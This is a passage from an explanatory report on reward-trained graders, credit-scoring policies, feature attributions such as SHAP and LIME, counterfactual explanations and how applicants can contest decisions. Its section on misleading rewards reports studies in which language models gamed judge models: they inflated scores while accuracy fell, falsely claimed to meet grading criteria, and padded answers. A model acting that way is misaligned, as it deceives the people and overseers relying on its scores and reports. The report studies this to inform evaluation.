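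Suppose the human score is 8, and the model gives 8 three times, 7 twice, 9 twice and 6 once. The average reward is −0.75. The responses with the correct score are 0.75 above the average, so training makes them more likely. It makes the others less likely, especially the one with a 6. As *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) explains, the method also divides these differences by the spread of the rewards, and a group with identical rewards provides no signal.

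Training gives every word in a response the same credit, so if a response with the right score praises a paragraph that isn't in the essay, training makes that praise more likely too. For essays marked on several traits, *Trait-Aware Policy Optimization for Autoregressive Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (2026) reduces this problem by using the error on each trait to adjust the score for that trait.

Jin and colleagues measured agreement with human scores on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their full system reached 0.803, compared with 0.784 for a model trained on the human scores in the ordinary way. When the reward depended only on the score, agreement was almost the same, at 0.802, but the feedback got much worse. On one of the eight essay tasks, agreement rose from 0.05 to above 0.83 during training, while feedback quality rose from 0.64 to 0.70 and then fell to 0.43. The researchers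 suggest that the model at first used the feedback to work out the score, then learned to predict the score without it.

Essays come with human scores, so a developer can check this grader much like an ordinary model. Feedback and many kinds of work may have no agreed score. Developers then often train a second model, called a reward model, to supply the reward. People compare pairs of answers, and training sets the reward model's parameters so that the answers they prefer get higher rewards. If two answers get rewards *a* and *b*, a common formula for the probability that people prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(*b*−*a*)). If *a* is 2 higher than *b*, that probability is about 88%.

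The reward model may itself be a large network, in which case nobody can easily tell why it scores one answer higher than another. An employer that inspects a finished grader has the parameters that the reward model helped to shape, but may never see the reward model.

Some developers replace the single judgment with a checklist. Jin and colleagues wrote 166 yes-or-no items about good feedback and had a language model decide which ones each piece of feedback met. In a test on 136 pairs of feedback, the model matched the experts' preference 125 times with the checklist and 107 times without it. Anyone can read the items, but the model that applies them is still opaque. *VEHME* (2025), which describes a grader of handwritten mathematics, also uses a language model to supply part of the reward. These are research systems for schoolwork and mathematics, and much less evidence has been published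 on reward-trained graders of interviews or job performance.

### Outcomes seen only for the selected

Ordinary models also lack outcomes for refused applicants, but a policy that learns from its own decisions can make this problem worse because those decisions determine what data it gets next.

Suppose 1,000 people with short credit histories apply for loans. A loan officer approves 100 of them after reading their employers' letters, which the model doesn't use. Five of the 100 default. Of the 900 the officer refused, 360 would have defaulted.

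| Applicants | Number | Defaults | Default rate | Does the lender know? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 100 | 5 | 5% | yes |
| refused | 900 | 360 | 40% | no |
| all | 1,000 | 365 | 36.5% | no |

A model trained on the approved loans predicts a 5% default risk for everyone with a short history. If the lender lets the model decide alone, the model approves all 1,000 applicants, and 365 default instead of the predicted 50. Testing the model on more of the officer's approved loans would not have revealed the error, because about 5% of those borrowers default too.

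Exploration can reveal the default rate among refused applicants. If the lender approves 50 of the 900 refused applicants at random, about 20 will default, which gives an estimated rate of roughly 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Those 20 bad loans hurt the borrowers as well as the lender. Zhao and colleagues write that randomized trials are often infeasible in personal lending because they are risky and repayment takes so long to observe.

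Exploration also makes decisions harder to explain. In the example, 50 people get loans and 850 similar people don't, and the only reason is a random draw. A method like the one in *Hiring as Exploration* has a reason for each choice, but the reason may seem odd to an applicant. Someone could get an interview in January and be turned down in June with the same résumé, because the company had since interviewed enough similar people for the bonus to shrink. Training on simulated customers, as Bousoulas and Grassitelli did, avoids experimenting on real people, but the policy may work poorly for them if the simulation is inaccurate.

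### Checking a system that keeps changing

In *Hiring as Exploration*, retraining after every 100 applicants produced about 400 versions of each model in 16 months. A proof about one version may not hold for the next. The banks in the ECB workshops avoided this problem by not letting their models learn after deployment, but a bandit method that stops learning loses the benefit of exploring.

Some properties can survive retraining if engineers build them into the model. Zhao and colleagues designed their model so that a higher credit limit can never lower the predicted risk, whatever the data. This design does not guarantee that the predictions are correct.

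Verifying the effects of a series of decisions is harder still. If a policy with ten possible actions makes a decision every month, there are 10^24 possible sequences for one customer over two years. A verifier could prove a rule about each decision, for example that no credit limit exceeds 10,000. To prove anything about a customer's eventual debt, it would also need a model of how people respond to higher limits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that a policy's value in use may differ from its value when tested on historical data.

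### When a high reward is misleading

*RubricArmor* (2026) defines reward hacking as raising an imperfect measure in a way that lowers performance on the real goal. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model was trained on school mathematics while a smaller language model judged its answers. Even though the judge had access to the correct answers, its scores soon rose sharply while the trained model's accuracy on test problems peaked early. Penalizing large changes from the original model, among other methods, prevented most of this.

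*OPD Before RL* (2026) found that, during training, a model's answers increasingly included claims that they met the grading criteria, even when the required explanation was missing. When a language model regraded 3,082 answers flagged for such claims, with instructions not to reward the claims alone, the average score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites evidence that models trained on human feedback can also earn higher rewards by writing longer answers.

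These experiments are about models that answer questions. A model that grades people could fail in the same way if its reward came from a similar judge, but there is little direct evidence on how often this happens.

A policy can also do what its reward encourages and still harm people. Bord and colleagues found that each quarter American banks raise the credit limits of almost 4% of cardholders who carry debt from month to month, compared with 2% of those who always pay in full. Those who carry debt are also the most profitable, and after an increase their debt typically grows by about 30% of the extra credit. A policy rewarded for profit could learn to favor the same customers without anyone deciding that it should. Britain now prohibits such increases for people in persistent debt, and engineers could impose that rule on a policy directly instead of relying on the reward to produce it.

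### What explanation methods can do

Some policies already calculate part of an explanation. The network that Bousoulas and Grassitelli trained estimates the future reward of each possible action and normally takes the one with the highest estimate. Since their reward is revenue minus losses, engineers could train separate estimates of the two. With invented numbers, the result might be:

| Action | Expected revenue | Expected loss | Expected profit |
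|---|---|---|---|
| keep the limit | 400 | 90 | 310 |
| raise it by 4% | 450 | 160 | 290 |

The bank could then tell the customer that it kept the limit because a raise would probably have lost more money than it earned. A list of important inputs might show only that rising card use mattered, which could mean either more interest or more risk. But the table doesn't show why the expected loss is 160. That estimate may be wrong, and it comes from a network whose two hidden layers have 17,280 parameters.

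Researchers have also adapted methods from ordinary machine learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites methods that estimate how much each input contributed to an action, methods that look for a change in the situation that would have led to a different action, and policies in the form of decision trees. The examples include a robot that moves a lever and a system that controls traffic lights. Engineers can check an explanation by rerunning a traffic simulation, but a bank can't rerun a customer's year with a different credit limit.

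Hardly anyone has tested such explanations on people a reward-trained system has evaluated. Even for essay feedback, Jin and colleagues had two engineers, not students, compare their models, and they left it to future work to test whether the feedback helps anyone write better.

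## Can a score be divided into reasons?

A refused borrower usually gets a short list of reasons, most important first, such as heavy use of credit and a recent missed payment. American law requires lenders to give applicants such reasons. If the loan formula were only −3 + 2*u* + 0.5*d*, each input would have its own term, which would show how much that input added to the score. But the formula also contains 1.5*ud*, which depends on both inputs, so someone has to decide how much of it to attribute to each.

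An attribution divides a score, or the gap between two scores, among the inputs. The reasons given for a score usually come from one, and the best-known kind of attribution is the Shapley value.

### Splitting the gap between two applicants

The refused applicant has *u* = 0.9 and *d* = 1, which gives a score of 0.65. To explain this score, the lender chooses a reference applicant for comparison. Suppose it picks an approved person with *u* = 0.3 and *d* = 0, whose score is −2.4. The gap to explain is 3.05. One can turn the reference applicant's record into the refused applicant's record one input at a time, noting how much the score rises at each step. Because of the interaction, the result depends on the order:

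| Order of changes | Added by credit use | Added by the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| credit use first | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| missed payment first | 2.10 | 0.95 |
| average (Shapley value) | 1.65 | 1.40 |

The Shapley value of an input is its average effect over all possible orders. Let *v*(*S*) be the score of a record in which the inputs in the set *S* have the refused applicant's values and all others have the reference applicant's. With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *j* is

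*φ*(*j*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *j*, including the empty set, and |*S*| is the number of inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. With two inputs, there are two such sets, each with a weight of 1/2.

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. It is the only rule with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the whole gap, an input that never affects the score gets nothing, two inputs with identical effects get equal shares, and if a score is the sum of two models' scores, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two models.

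These properties make the Shapley value a reasonable convention, but its shares don't show the interaction between the two changes. Starting from the reference applicant, higher credit use alone adds 1.2 and the missed payment alone adds 0.95. The other 0.9 appears only when both change, and the Shapley value gives half of it to each. With only one change, the score would be −1.2 or −1.45, and the lender would still approve the loan. A letter that lists credit use first and the missed payment second would not mention that neither alone would have caused the refusal.

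### Compared with whom?

Suppose the lender picks a different approved applicant, with *u* = 0.8, *d* = 0 and a score of −1.4. The gap shrinks to 2.05, of which credit use gets 0.275 and the missed payment gets 1.775.

| Reference applicant | Gap | Credit use | Missed payment | Leading reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u* = 0.3, *d* = 0 | 3.05 | 1.65 | 1.40 | credit use |
| *u* = 0.8, *d* = 0 | 2.05 | 0.275 | 1.775 | missed payment |

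The leading reason has changed, although the refused applicant and the model are the same. Both calculations are correct. The refused applicant uses far more credit than the first reference applicant but only slightly more than the second.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found the same reversal in simulated credit records. They trained boosted trees to predict default and set a cutoff that declined the riskiest 20% of applicants. They compared each of about 2,000 declined applicants with 50 approved ones whose scores were just good enough. They chose these 50 once at random and once by taking those the model treated as most similar to the declined applicant. The leading reason differed between the two methods for 32% of the declined applicants.

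One of these applicants had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of a credit limit of $30,809. The randomly chosen reference applicants also used 53% of their credit on average, but only 54% of them had ever been late with a payment. Compared with this random group, late payments accounted for 1.87 of a gap of 1.76, and credit use for −0.07. One share can exceed the whole gap because others are negative. The similar reference applicants had all been late with a payment, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with this similar group, credit use accounted for 1.14 and late payments for 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

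The choice of reference applicants mattered more than errors in the model. The researchers had written the rule that determined default in the simulation, so they could repeat the attribution using the true risks instead of the model's estimates. When they kept the same reference applicants, the leading reason stayed the same for 93% of the declined applicants.

### What moved the score and what a fact says about default

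An input can be a reason for a score without being good evidence about the borrower. Sudjianto and Burakov measure the evidence an input provides by comparing the log odds of default given the whole record with the log odds given everything except that input.

Suppose that, among people with one missed payment, half use 90% of their credit and half use 20%, and that the loan model's probabilities are correct. The two halves have default probabilities of 66% and 14%, which average 40%. Learning that a person is in the first half raises the probability from 40% to 66%, which adds 1.06 to the log odds. This figure depends on how common each level of credit use is among people with one missed payment, but not on which approved applicant the lender uses for comparison.

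If a record lists the same missed payment in two places, neither entry adds evidence once the other is known. The model may still use both, and both may then get a large share of the gap. In the simulation, the declined applicants' late payments accounted for an average of 0.85 of the gap to the randomly chosen reference applicants, but added only 0.47 to the log odds of default once the rest of the record was known. For credit cards and similar accounts, the figures were 0.42 and 0.19. Late payments and recent applications for credit already provide much of the evidence of financial stress that a heavily used card does.

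An applicant needs the attribution to learn why their score was low, and the evidence to learn what a particular fact indicates about them. The evidence is harder to estimate. A lender that has outcomes only for people it approved would estimate it for a different population. In the simulation, restricting the population this way raised the evidence from late payments by an average of 0.74 for declined applicants.

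### Running the explanation again

An exact Shapley calculation for two inputs needs four scores. For 20 inputs it needs 2^20, or about a million scores, and comparing the applicant with 100 reference applicants takes about 100 million. SHAP, the most common software for this purpose, therefore often estimates the values by sampling the sets of inputs, and it may also sample the reference applicants, whose records are called the background data.

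Even a small sampling error can change the leading reason. Suppose 86% of approved applicants are like the first reference applicant in the loan example and 14% are like the second. Averaged over all of them, credit use gets 1.46 and the missed payment gets 1.45. In a random sample of 100, credit use leads if at least 86 are like the first, and the missed payment leads otherwise. Two such samples would give different leading reasons about half the time, although the numbers would hardly change.

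Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how often this happens with real data. They used four datasets and five kinds of model: single decision trees, random forests (averages of many trees), boosted trees and two kinds of neural network. For each person in the test data they ran SHAP five times on the same trained model, drawing 100 background records each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The disagreement was greatest for one of the neural networks, a small transformer:

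| Data | Inputs | People tested | Pairs of runs with different top-three inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 16 | 198 | 28% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% |
| Census income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% |

On the German credit data, most of these differences were lower in the list, and the leading input differed in only 4.4% of pairs. On Give Me Some Credit, a large dataset on late payment, the leading input differed in 43% of pairs, and 68% of people did not get the same leading reason in all five runs.

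A common stability check measures the distance between two sets of SHAP values. By that measure, almost no pair of runs differed by more than the researchers' benchmark for random variation. The values changed little between runs, but many were nearly equal, so small changes reordered the inputs. An applicant who receives only the ranked list can't see how close the values were.

In one German credit case, the model estimated a 94% probability that the applicant was a bad risk. In one of five runs, the top three reasons were the loan amount, the applicant's existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the state of the checking account and credit history. No input was in the top three in more than three of the runs. This was an extreme case. For the median applicant in the dataset, three inputs were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

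More background data makes the top threes differ less often. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top threes fell from 49% with 100 records to 19% with 1,600. On the diabetes data, it fell to about zero with all 313 training records. On the German credit data, 9 to 13% of pairs still differed for the neural networks under most sampling methods, even with all 790 training records, because SHAP was also sampling from the 65,536 possible sets of inputs.

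Stable reasons can still be wrong. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the background data with 100 typical records found by a clustering program, which made the results vary much less between runs. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three inputs differed from those found with the full background data in 78 to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model. For the single decision tree, they differed in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% when random samples were used.

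### Other methods, other reasons

LIME, another widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's record and has the model score them. It then fits a weighted sum of the inputs to those scores, with copies closer to the original counting for more, and presents the weights as the explanation. For the refused applicant in the loan example, the weights would be about 3.5 for credit use and 1.85 for missed payments.

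These weights are slopes, not shares of a gap, and their order depends on the units. If credit use is measured in percentage points, its weight is 0.035 instead of 3.5. One remedy is to multiply each weight by a typical difference between applicants. If that difference is 0.3 for credit use and 1 for missed payments, the results are 1.05 and 1.85, so missed payments rank first, but the Shapley value with the first reference applicant ranked credit use first.

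Integrated gradients, which developers use mainly for neural networks, follows a straight line from the reference record to the applicant's and adds up the effect of each input along the way. For the loan model and the first reference applicant, it gives 1.65 and 1.40, the same as the Shapley value. When the interaction is more complicated, the two methods can differ without either being wrong. If a score is *u* times the square of *d*, and both inputs rise from 0 to 1, the Shapley value gives each input half of the increase, while integrated gradients gives *u* a third and *d* two-thirds.

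For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all knew that the numbers from LIME and SHAP aren't comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on which inputs mattered most.

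The researchers then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favorite method, or didn't know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. That could reduce confusion, but two methods can agree on a ranking that doesn't answer the applicant's question.

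Attributions can also be deliberately misleading, because a dishonest provider can manipulate them to look harmless.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

It is unsafe to read a positive share as advice about which way to change an input, though people often do. The two-unit network that failed the monotonicity check shows why. For someone with *u* = 0.9, its risk score was −1.4 with no missed payments and 0.9 with four. If the reference applicant has the same credit use and no missed payments, the whole gap of 2.3 is attributed to missed payments. Yet three missed payments would give a worse score, 1.9, and five a better one, −0.1. A monotonic model could produce the same attribution but give a better score for three missed payments and a worse one for five.

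Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Suppose a user sees the attribution for one input and has to decide which of two ways the score responds to small changes in that input. No attribution method that is complete and linear can guarantee the user better accuracy than random guessing. A method is complete if the shares add up to the gap between the person's score and the average reference score, and linear if, in a model without interactions, each input gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

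The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the input varies continuously and some of the reference data lie outside the range of small changes the user is asking about. The second is that the model comes from a class rich enough to behave in either of the two ways near the applicant and to vary freely elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough. A lender that has proved its model monotonic can use that proof, rather than the attribution, to rule out one of the two behaviors.

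Since the theorem concerns the worst case, Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five datasets of ordinary records and three of images, with ten networks for each. They used each method to judge whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On the ordinary records, LIME and simple slopes were sometimes much better, which makes sense because the questions were about small changes. The researchers suggest changing the input and running the model again to see what happens. This takes many runs if the question covers several inputs at once, about 20,000 in their example with ten inputs.

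In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked what a person can learn about how a model treats other people from an explanation of their own score. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of scores for other records that the person's score alone does not rule out. They proved that exact SHAP values are uninformative if the person knows only that the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth.

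The proof assumes that the inputs vary continuously. The applicant's SHAP values then depend only on the average score and on the scores of records that match the applicant's exactly in at least one input. Other people's records almost never match exactly, so a deep enough tree can put each person in a tiny separate region and give them any score without changing the applicant's SHAP values. The same is true when SHAP values are given for any finite number of applicants.

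SHAP values become informative if the recipient knows a limit on the tree's depth, but this may not help much in practice. Five hundred boosted trees, each four levels deep, are equivalent to one tree with at most 2,000 levels. The positive result covers such a tree, but its proof relies on a sample of more than 2^2000 records. The negative result also uses a strict standard, under which information counts only if it lets the recipient rule something out with certainty. Günther and colleagues do not determine what people could learn if high probability were enough.

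Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that a ranking of inputs by importance can't be faithful, stable and complete at once if the inputs rise and fall together. They checked the proof by computer. A ranking is faithful if it matches the importance of the inputs in the trained model, stable if retraining doesn't change it, and complete if it puts every input above or below every other. The theorem assumes that retraining can produce one good model in which the first of two related inputs is more important and another in which the second is. A ranking that is faithful to both models must change from one to the other, so it isn't stable. The only way to avoid this is to declare a tie, which makes the ranking incomplete.

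When two inputs are interchangeable, such as card use this month and card use last month, chance determines which one ranks higher. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Their theorem concerns an input's importance to the model as a whole, not its importance to one person's score, and it doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular model.

Models can rank inputs differently even when the inputs are unrelated. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, Li (2026) simulated credit scores using a simple formula with four independent inputs. Several types of model learned the formula with low error. In one, the SHAP value was 24 for the share of credit in use and 22.4 for late payments, while in another the values were 22.6 and 25.4.

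*The Query Channel* (2026) identifies a limit that applies even when a simple explanation exists. Methods such as LIME and sampled SHAP test a model by hiding some inputs and measuring how the output changes. If the explanation requires more information than these outputs can carry, no analysis of them can recover it reliably.

### What better practice can fix

Defenders of attribution can reply that some of these faults come from shortcuts in the calculation. For the tree-based models common in credit scoring, a version of SHAP called TreeSHAP can calculate the values exactly from the branches. Sudjianto and Burakov also avoided sampling the sets of inputs by putting related inputs into six groups, so each reference applicant required only 64 scores, and 50 required 3,200. If the lender also uses the same reference applicants for every run, the same model and record always produce the same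 reasons.

Where sampling is unavoidable, a lender can repeat it and report how much the results vary. Hwang and colleagues suggest reporting the range of values and ranks for each input and the number of runs in which it reached the top three. In one of their setups, a run on the 9,000 people in Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per person. Five runs for each refused applicant would therefore often be practical. The refusal letter could then say that several reasons were about equally important, instead of giving an order that might change on the next run.

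Averaging can also reduce the instability caused by retraining. In the tests by Caraker and colleagues, averaging the importance of each input over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, with interchangeable inputs reported as tied. But an average over 25 models doesn't explain the score from the one model the lender used to refuse the applicant. The lender could solve this by basing the decision on the average of the 25 scores, because the Shapley values of that average are exactly the averages of the separate models' Shapley values.

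The choice of reference applicants still matters when attributions are calculated exactly. Sudjianto and Burakov calculated every attribution exactly for their chosen reference applicants, but the leading reason changed for nearly a third of declined applicants when they chose different ones. Even an exact share of the gap in scores isn't evidence about default, and it doesn't show how the score would respond to a change in the record. The theorem about SHAP and deep trees already assumes exact values, so calculating them exactly doesn't avoid its conclusion.

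A lender has good reason to group a card's balance, its limit and the percentage of the limit in use when dividing up a score. If the calculation treated them separately, it would combine one person's balance with another's limit and score records with inconsistent figures. But if the group gets the largest share of the score, the lender still has to decide whether to tell the applicant that the balance was too high, the limit too low or the percentage in use too large. The lender can't simply switch between the group's share and separate shares for the three inputs, because the separate shares don't generally add up to the group's.

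Choosing the reference applicants is a policy decision that people can dispute, just as they can dispute a cutoff. Comparing applicants with everyone who was narrowly approved shows how they differ from the people who got loans. Comparing them with similar people who were approved may show a smaller difference that they could realistically change. If a lender chooses the comparison group before it scores anyone and identifies that group in the letter, it at least can't pick the comparison that gives the most convenient reason.

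## Do explanations help people change or contest a score?

A refused loan applicant may want to get the next loan, correct a mistake in their record, or argue that the refusal was wrong even though the record was accurate. To get the next loan, they need to know of a change they can make that will still raise their score when they reapply. To correct a mistake, they need to see the record the lender used. To contest the judgment, they need evidence that the score is wrong about them or was based on information the model should not have used.

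An attribution does not reliably provide any of this, partly because the share it assigns to an input may not show whether changing that input would raise or lower the score.

### The nearest approved record

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have had to be different in their record to change the decision. In its example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and tells them it would have approved the loan if their income had been £45,000. The lender can give this counterfactual explanation without disclosing the model's parameters.

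Since many altered records would change the decision, the program looks for the nearest one. If *x* is the person's record, *x*′ an altered record, *y*′ the score needed and *D* the distance between the records, it solves

min over *x*′, max over *λ*: *λ*(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *D*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term penalizes missing the needed score, and the second is the size of the change. The program finds the best *x*′ for a given *λ*, then raises *λ* and tries again until the score is close enough. Unlike training, which adjusts the parameters, this search keeps them fixed and adjusts the record.

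For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

*D*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ |*x*(*k*) − *x*′(*k*)| / MAD(*k*)

The sum runs over all inputs *k*. MAD is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of people's values from the median, and dividing by it puts the inputs on a common scale. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

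The refused applicant in the loan example has credit use *u* = 0.9 and missed payments *d* = 1. With one missed payment, the score is −2.5 + 3.5*u*, so credit use must fall to about 0.43 to reach the cutoff of −1. With no missed payments, the applicant passes with credit use still at 0.9. Which of these two passing records is nearer to the applicant's own depends on how the lender scales the changes. If it divides the change in credit use by 0.3 and the change in missed payments by 1, the distances are 1.57 and 1, and the letter mentions the missed payment. If it divides the change in missed payments by 0.5 instead, the second distance doubles to 2 and the letter mentions credit use. The lender may have to choose the divisor for missed payments itself, because the MAD is zero when more than half of borrowers have no missed payments.

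Wachter and colleagues had similar trouble with a small network that predicted law students' grades. At first, their search returned earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, and a value of 0.3 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1. They fixed this by rescaling the inputs and restricting race to 0 or 1. They also recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, since the nearest one may not be the most useful.

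### When the advice doesn't work

Researchers use "recourse" to mean advice on how to get a better decision next time. A counterfactual can be poor recourse because the change it describes is impossible. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives the example of a job applicant who would have got an interview if they had been three years younger. Nobody can undo a missed payment either, although an applicant can wait until it is no longer recent.

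A program that leaves age unchanged may still overlook how inputs affect one another. On a card with a limit of 1,000, reducing credit use from 0.9 to 0.43 means repaying about 470. If the applicant misses a payment on another loan to free up the money, *d* rises to 2, the score is 0.14 and the lender refuses again. Huang and Grote cite a method by Karimi and colleagues that searches for the easiest action, including its effects on other inputs, instead of the nearest record. This requires a model of cause and effect, which Wachter and colleagues left out because such models are hard to build and explain.

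The applicant could also reach 0.43 without repaying anything, by getting the card's limit raised from 1,000 to 2,100. The model's estimate of default risk would fall from 66% to 27%, but the applicant would still owe 900 and might be no more likely to repay the new loan. If many applicants did this, credit use would predict default less accurately, and the lender would have a reason to retrain the model.

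Retraining can also make advice fail that was correct when given. Suppose the applicant repays the 470, but by then retraining has raised the parameter on credit use from 2 to 2.2. The score is now −0.91, so the lender refuses. The nearest change is especially likely to fail this way because it only just reaches the cutoff.

*Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity* (Jabbari, 2026) measured how much harder recourse becomes when several models are plausible. One experiment used 24 logistic regressions of similar accuracy, trained on the German credit data. It looked at people whom at least half of the models refused. Each person could change their inputs by a total distance of 2, measured in standard deviations. For example, they could change one input by two standard deviations, or four inputs by one each.

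| What the change must achieve | Share of cases in which an affordable change exists |
|---|---|
| satisfy one model (average over the 24) | 92.5% |
| satisfy each model, with a different change for each | 64.4% |
| satisfy all 24 models with the same change | 57.2% |

With a budget of 5, Jabbari's method found a change that satisfied all 24 models in 99.7% of cases. An applicant who can overshoot the cutoff is much safer, but many people can't. The burden may also differ between groups. On the Give Me Some Credit data, the method's success rates for people under 40 and those 40 or older differed by 36.7 percentage points at a budget of 5 and by 19.6 at a budget of 10. On the COMPAS data, the gap in success rates between men and women grew from 7.0 to 16.5 points when the budget rose from 1 to 2. Many of these estimates are imprecise.

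Changes that satisfied every known model sometimes failed on new ones. Jabbari also tested a method that finds the smallest change that 12 neural networks all accept. In only 0 to 2% of cases did all 50 new networks accept the resulting change. Most applicants face a less strict test, since they need only the lender's next model to accept them, but the result shows that the smallest change leaves little margin.

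Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could promise by contract to approve the loan if the applicant makes the stated change within a certain time. The lender would then bear the risk that its model changes, and would have a reason to recommend only changes that make repayment more likely.

### Mistakes in the record

Wachter and colleagues also see counterfactuals as a way to find wrong data. A lender may hold thousands of items about a person, and a counterfactual points to one that mattered. If the letter gives 0.43 as the credit use needed, but the applicant's card statement shows 0.3, the applicant knows something is wrong.

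But suppose the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name. Without it, the applicant would have passed with credit use at 0.9. A letter that recommends reducing credit use to 0.43 describes the model correctly, but an applicant who follows it will repay 470 unnecessarily. Huang and Grote make this point about a mortgage applicant whose debt-to-income ratio is wrong in the bank's files. Because such errors are roughly random, the bank can't ensure that the counterfactual will mention the incorrect item. They recommend showing people their records and asking them to confirm the details, then running the model again if anything changes. If the record is very long, a list of the items that mattered most would still help people decide what to check first.

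### Is an explanation enough to overturn a decision?

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that common explanations can't justify reversing a decision. They judge decisions by the decision maker's own standards. For example, a lender whose policy is to refuse people with more than a 27% chance of default makes a mistake if it refuses someone whose true chance, given an accurate record, is lower.

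In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a decision tree trained on the German credit data refused an applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Asking for 38 more shouldn't help, so the counterfactual reveals an error, but the error could be the approval at 1,382 rather than the refusal at 1,344. They prove that, in general, even if people's intuitions about credit are right, a conflict between an intuition and a counterfactual shows only that the model makes a wrong decision about some similar record. A conflict with a LIME explanation may show even less, because the estimated probability could be wrong for some similar record while every nearby decision is right.

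The tree was an extreme case. The researchers let it grow to 16 levels, and it was right 68% of the time, compared with 73% for a three-level tree. A lender that had verified that larger requests never help would not have this problem. How much the theorems matter in practice also depends on what the applicant is asking for. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to start a review from evidence strong enough to reverse a decision, and they require only the first. The extra 38 is clearly enough to start a review.

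Freiesleben and colleagues also deliberately leave out ethical objections, which a counterfactual can strongly support. In the law school example, the model would have predicted an average grade for one Black student if the student had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam and had been white. Huang and Grote argue that someone who would have got an interview if they were white can object on that ground alone, even if an extra year of experience would also have got them the interview.

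Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. An employer has little reason to volunteer a counterfactual about race when it could offer one about experience instead. A model might also favor white men without favoring white people or men in general, so checking for bias would require testing combinations of attributes, and ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,023 combinations.

To replace explanations, Freiesleben and colleagues propose three grounds for reversal: predictive multiplicity, wrong input values and overruling evidence that the model ignored.

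Their theorem on multiplicity assumes that the record is accurate and that the lender's model is drawn at random from a set of equally well-supported models. The chance that the model is wrong about a person is then at least the share of models that disagree with the majority about that person. If 70 of 100 models refuse an applicant and 30 approve, the chance of a wrong decision is at least 30%, because 70% of the models are wrong if the applicant should get the loan and 30% are wrong if not.

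The theorem is correct, but it is a weak basis for reversing a decision. Its bound is the minority's share of the models, which can't exceed 50%, so it can't show that a decision is more likely to be wrong than right. The bound is 30% whether 70 of 100 models support the refusal or only 30 do, although the applicant has a much better complaint in the second case. If all the models agree, the bound is zero, even if they are all wrong. Multiplicity therefore seems to be a reason to review a decision, much like a strange counterfactual.

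Wrong input values are stronger grounds for contesting a score. If the corrected record would pass, a lender that trusts its model has to accept that the refusal was a mistake.

Overruling evidence is relevant information that the model doesn't use. For example, a student whose essay is flagged by cheating-detection software might produce early drafts. Freiesleben and colleagues support this ground for contesting a decision with a theorem that, for ideal models, using more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions, where refusing someone who would have repaid counts as wrong. But this holds in general only when the cutoff is 50%. Suppose everyone in a group has a 25% chance of default, and a lender refuses anyone whose chance is above 27%. The lender approves the whole group and is wrong about 25% of them. New evidence then splits the group into two halves, with chances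 of 20% and 30%. The lender now refuses the second half, 70% of whom would have repaid, and is wrong about 45% of the whole group. The evidence still benefits a lender that set its cutoff to reflect the higher cost of a default, even though the lender makes more mistakes.

Applicants also choose what to submit, and few will send evidence against themselves. Someone has to decide how much weight to give a favorable letter, without a model trained on such letters. Even so, ignoring the student's drafts would be hard to defend.

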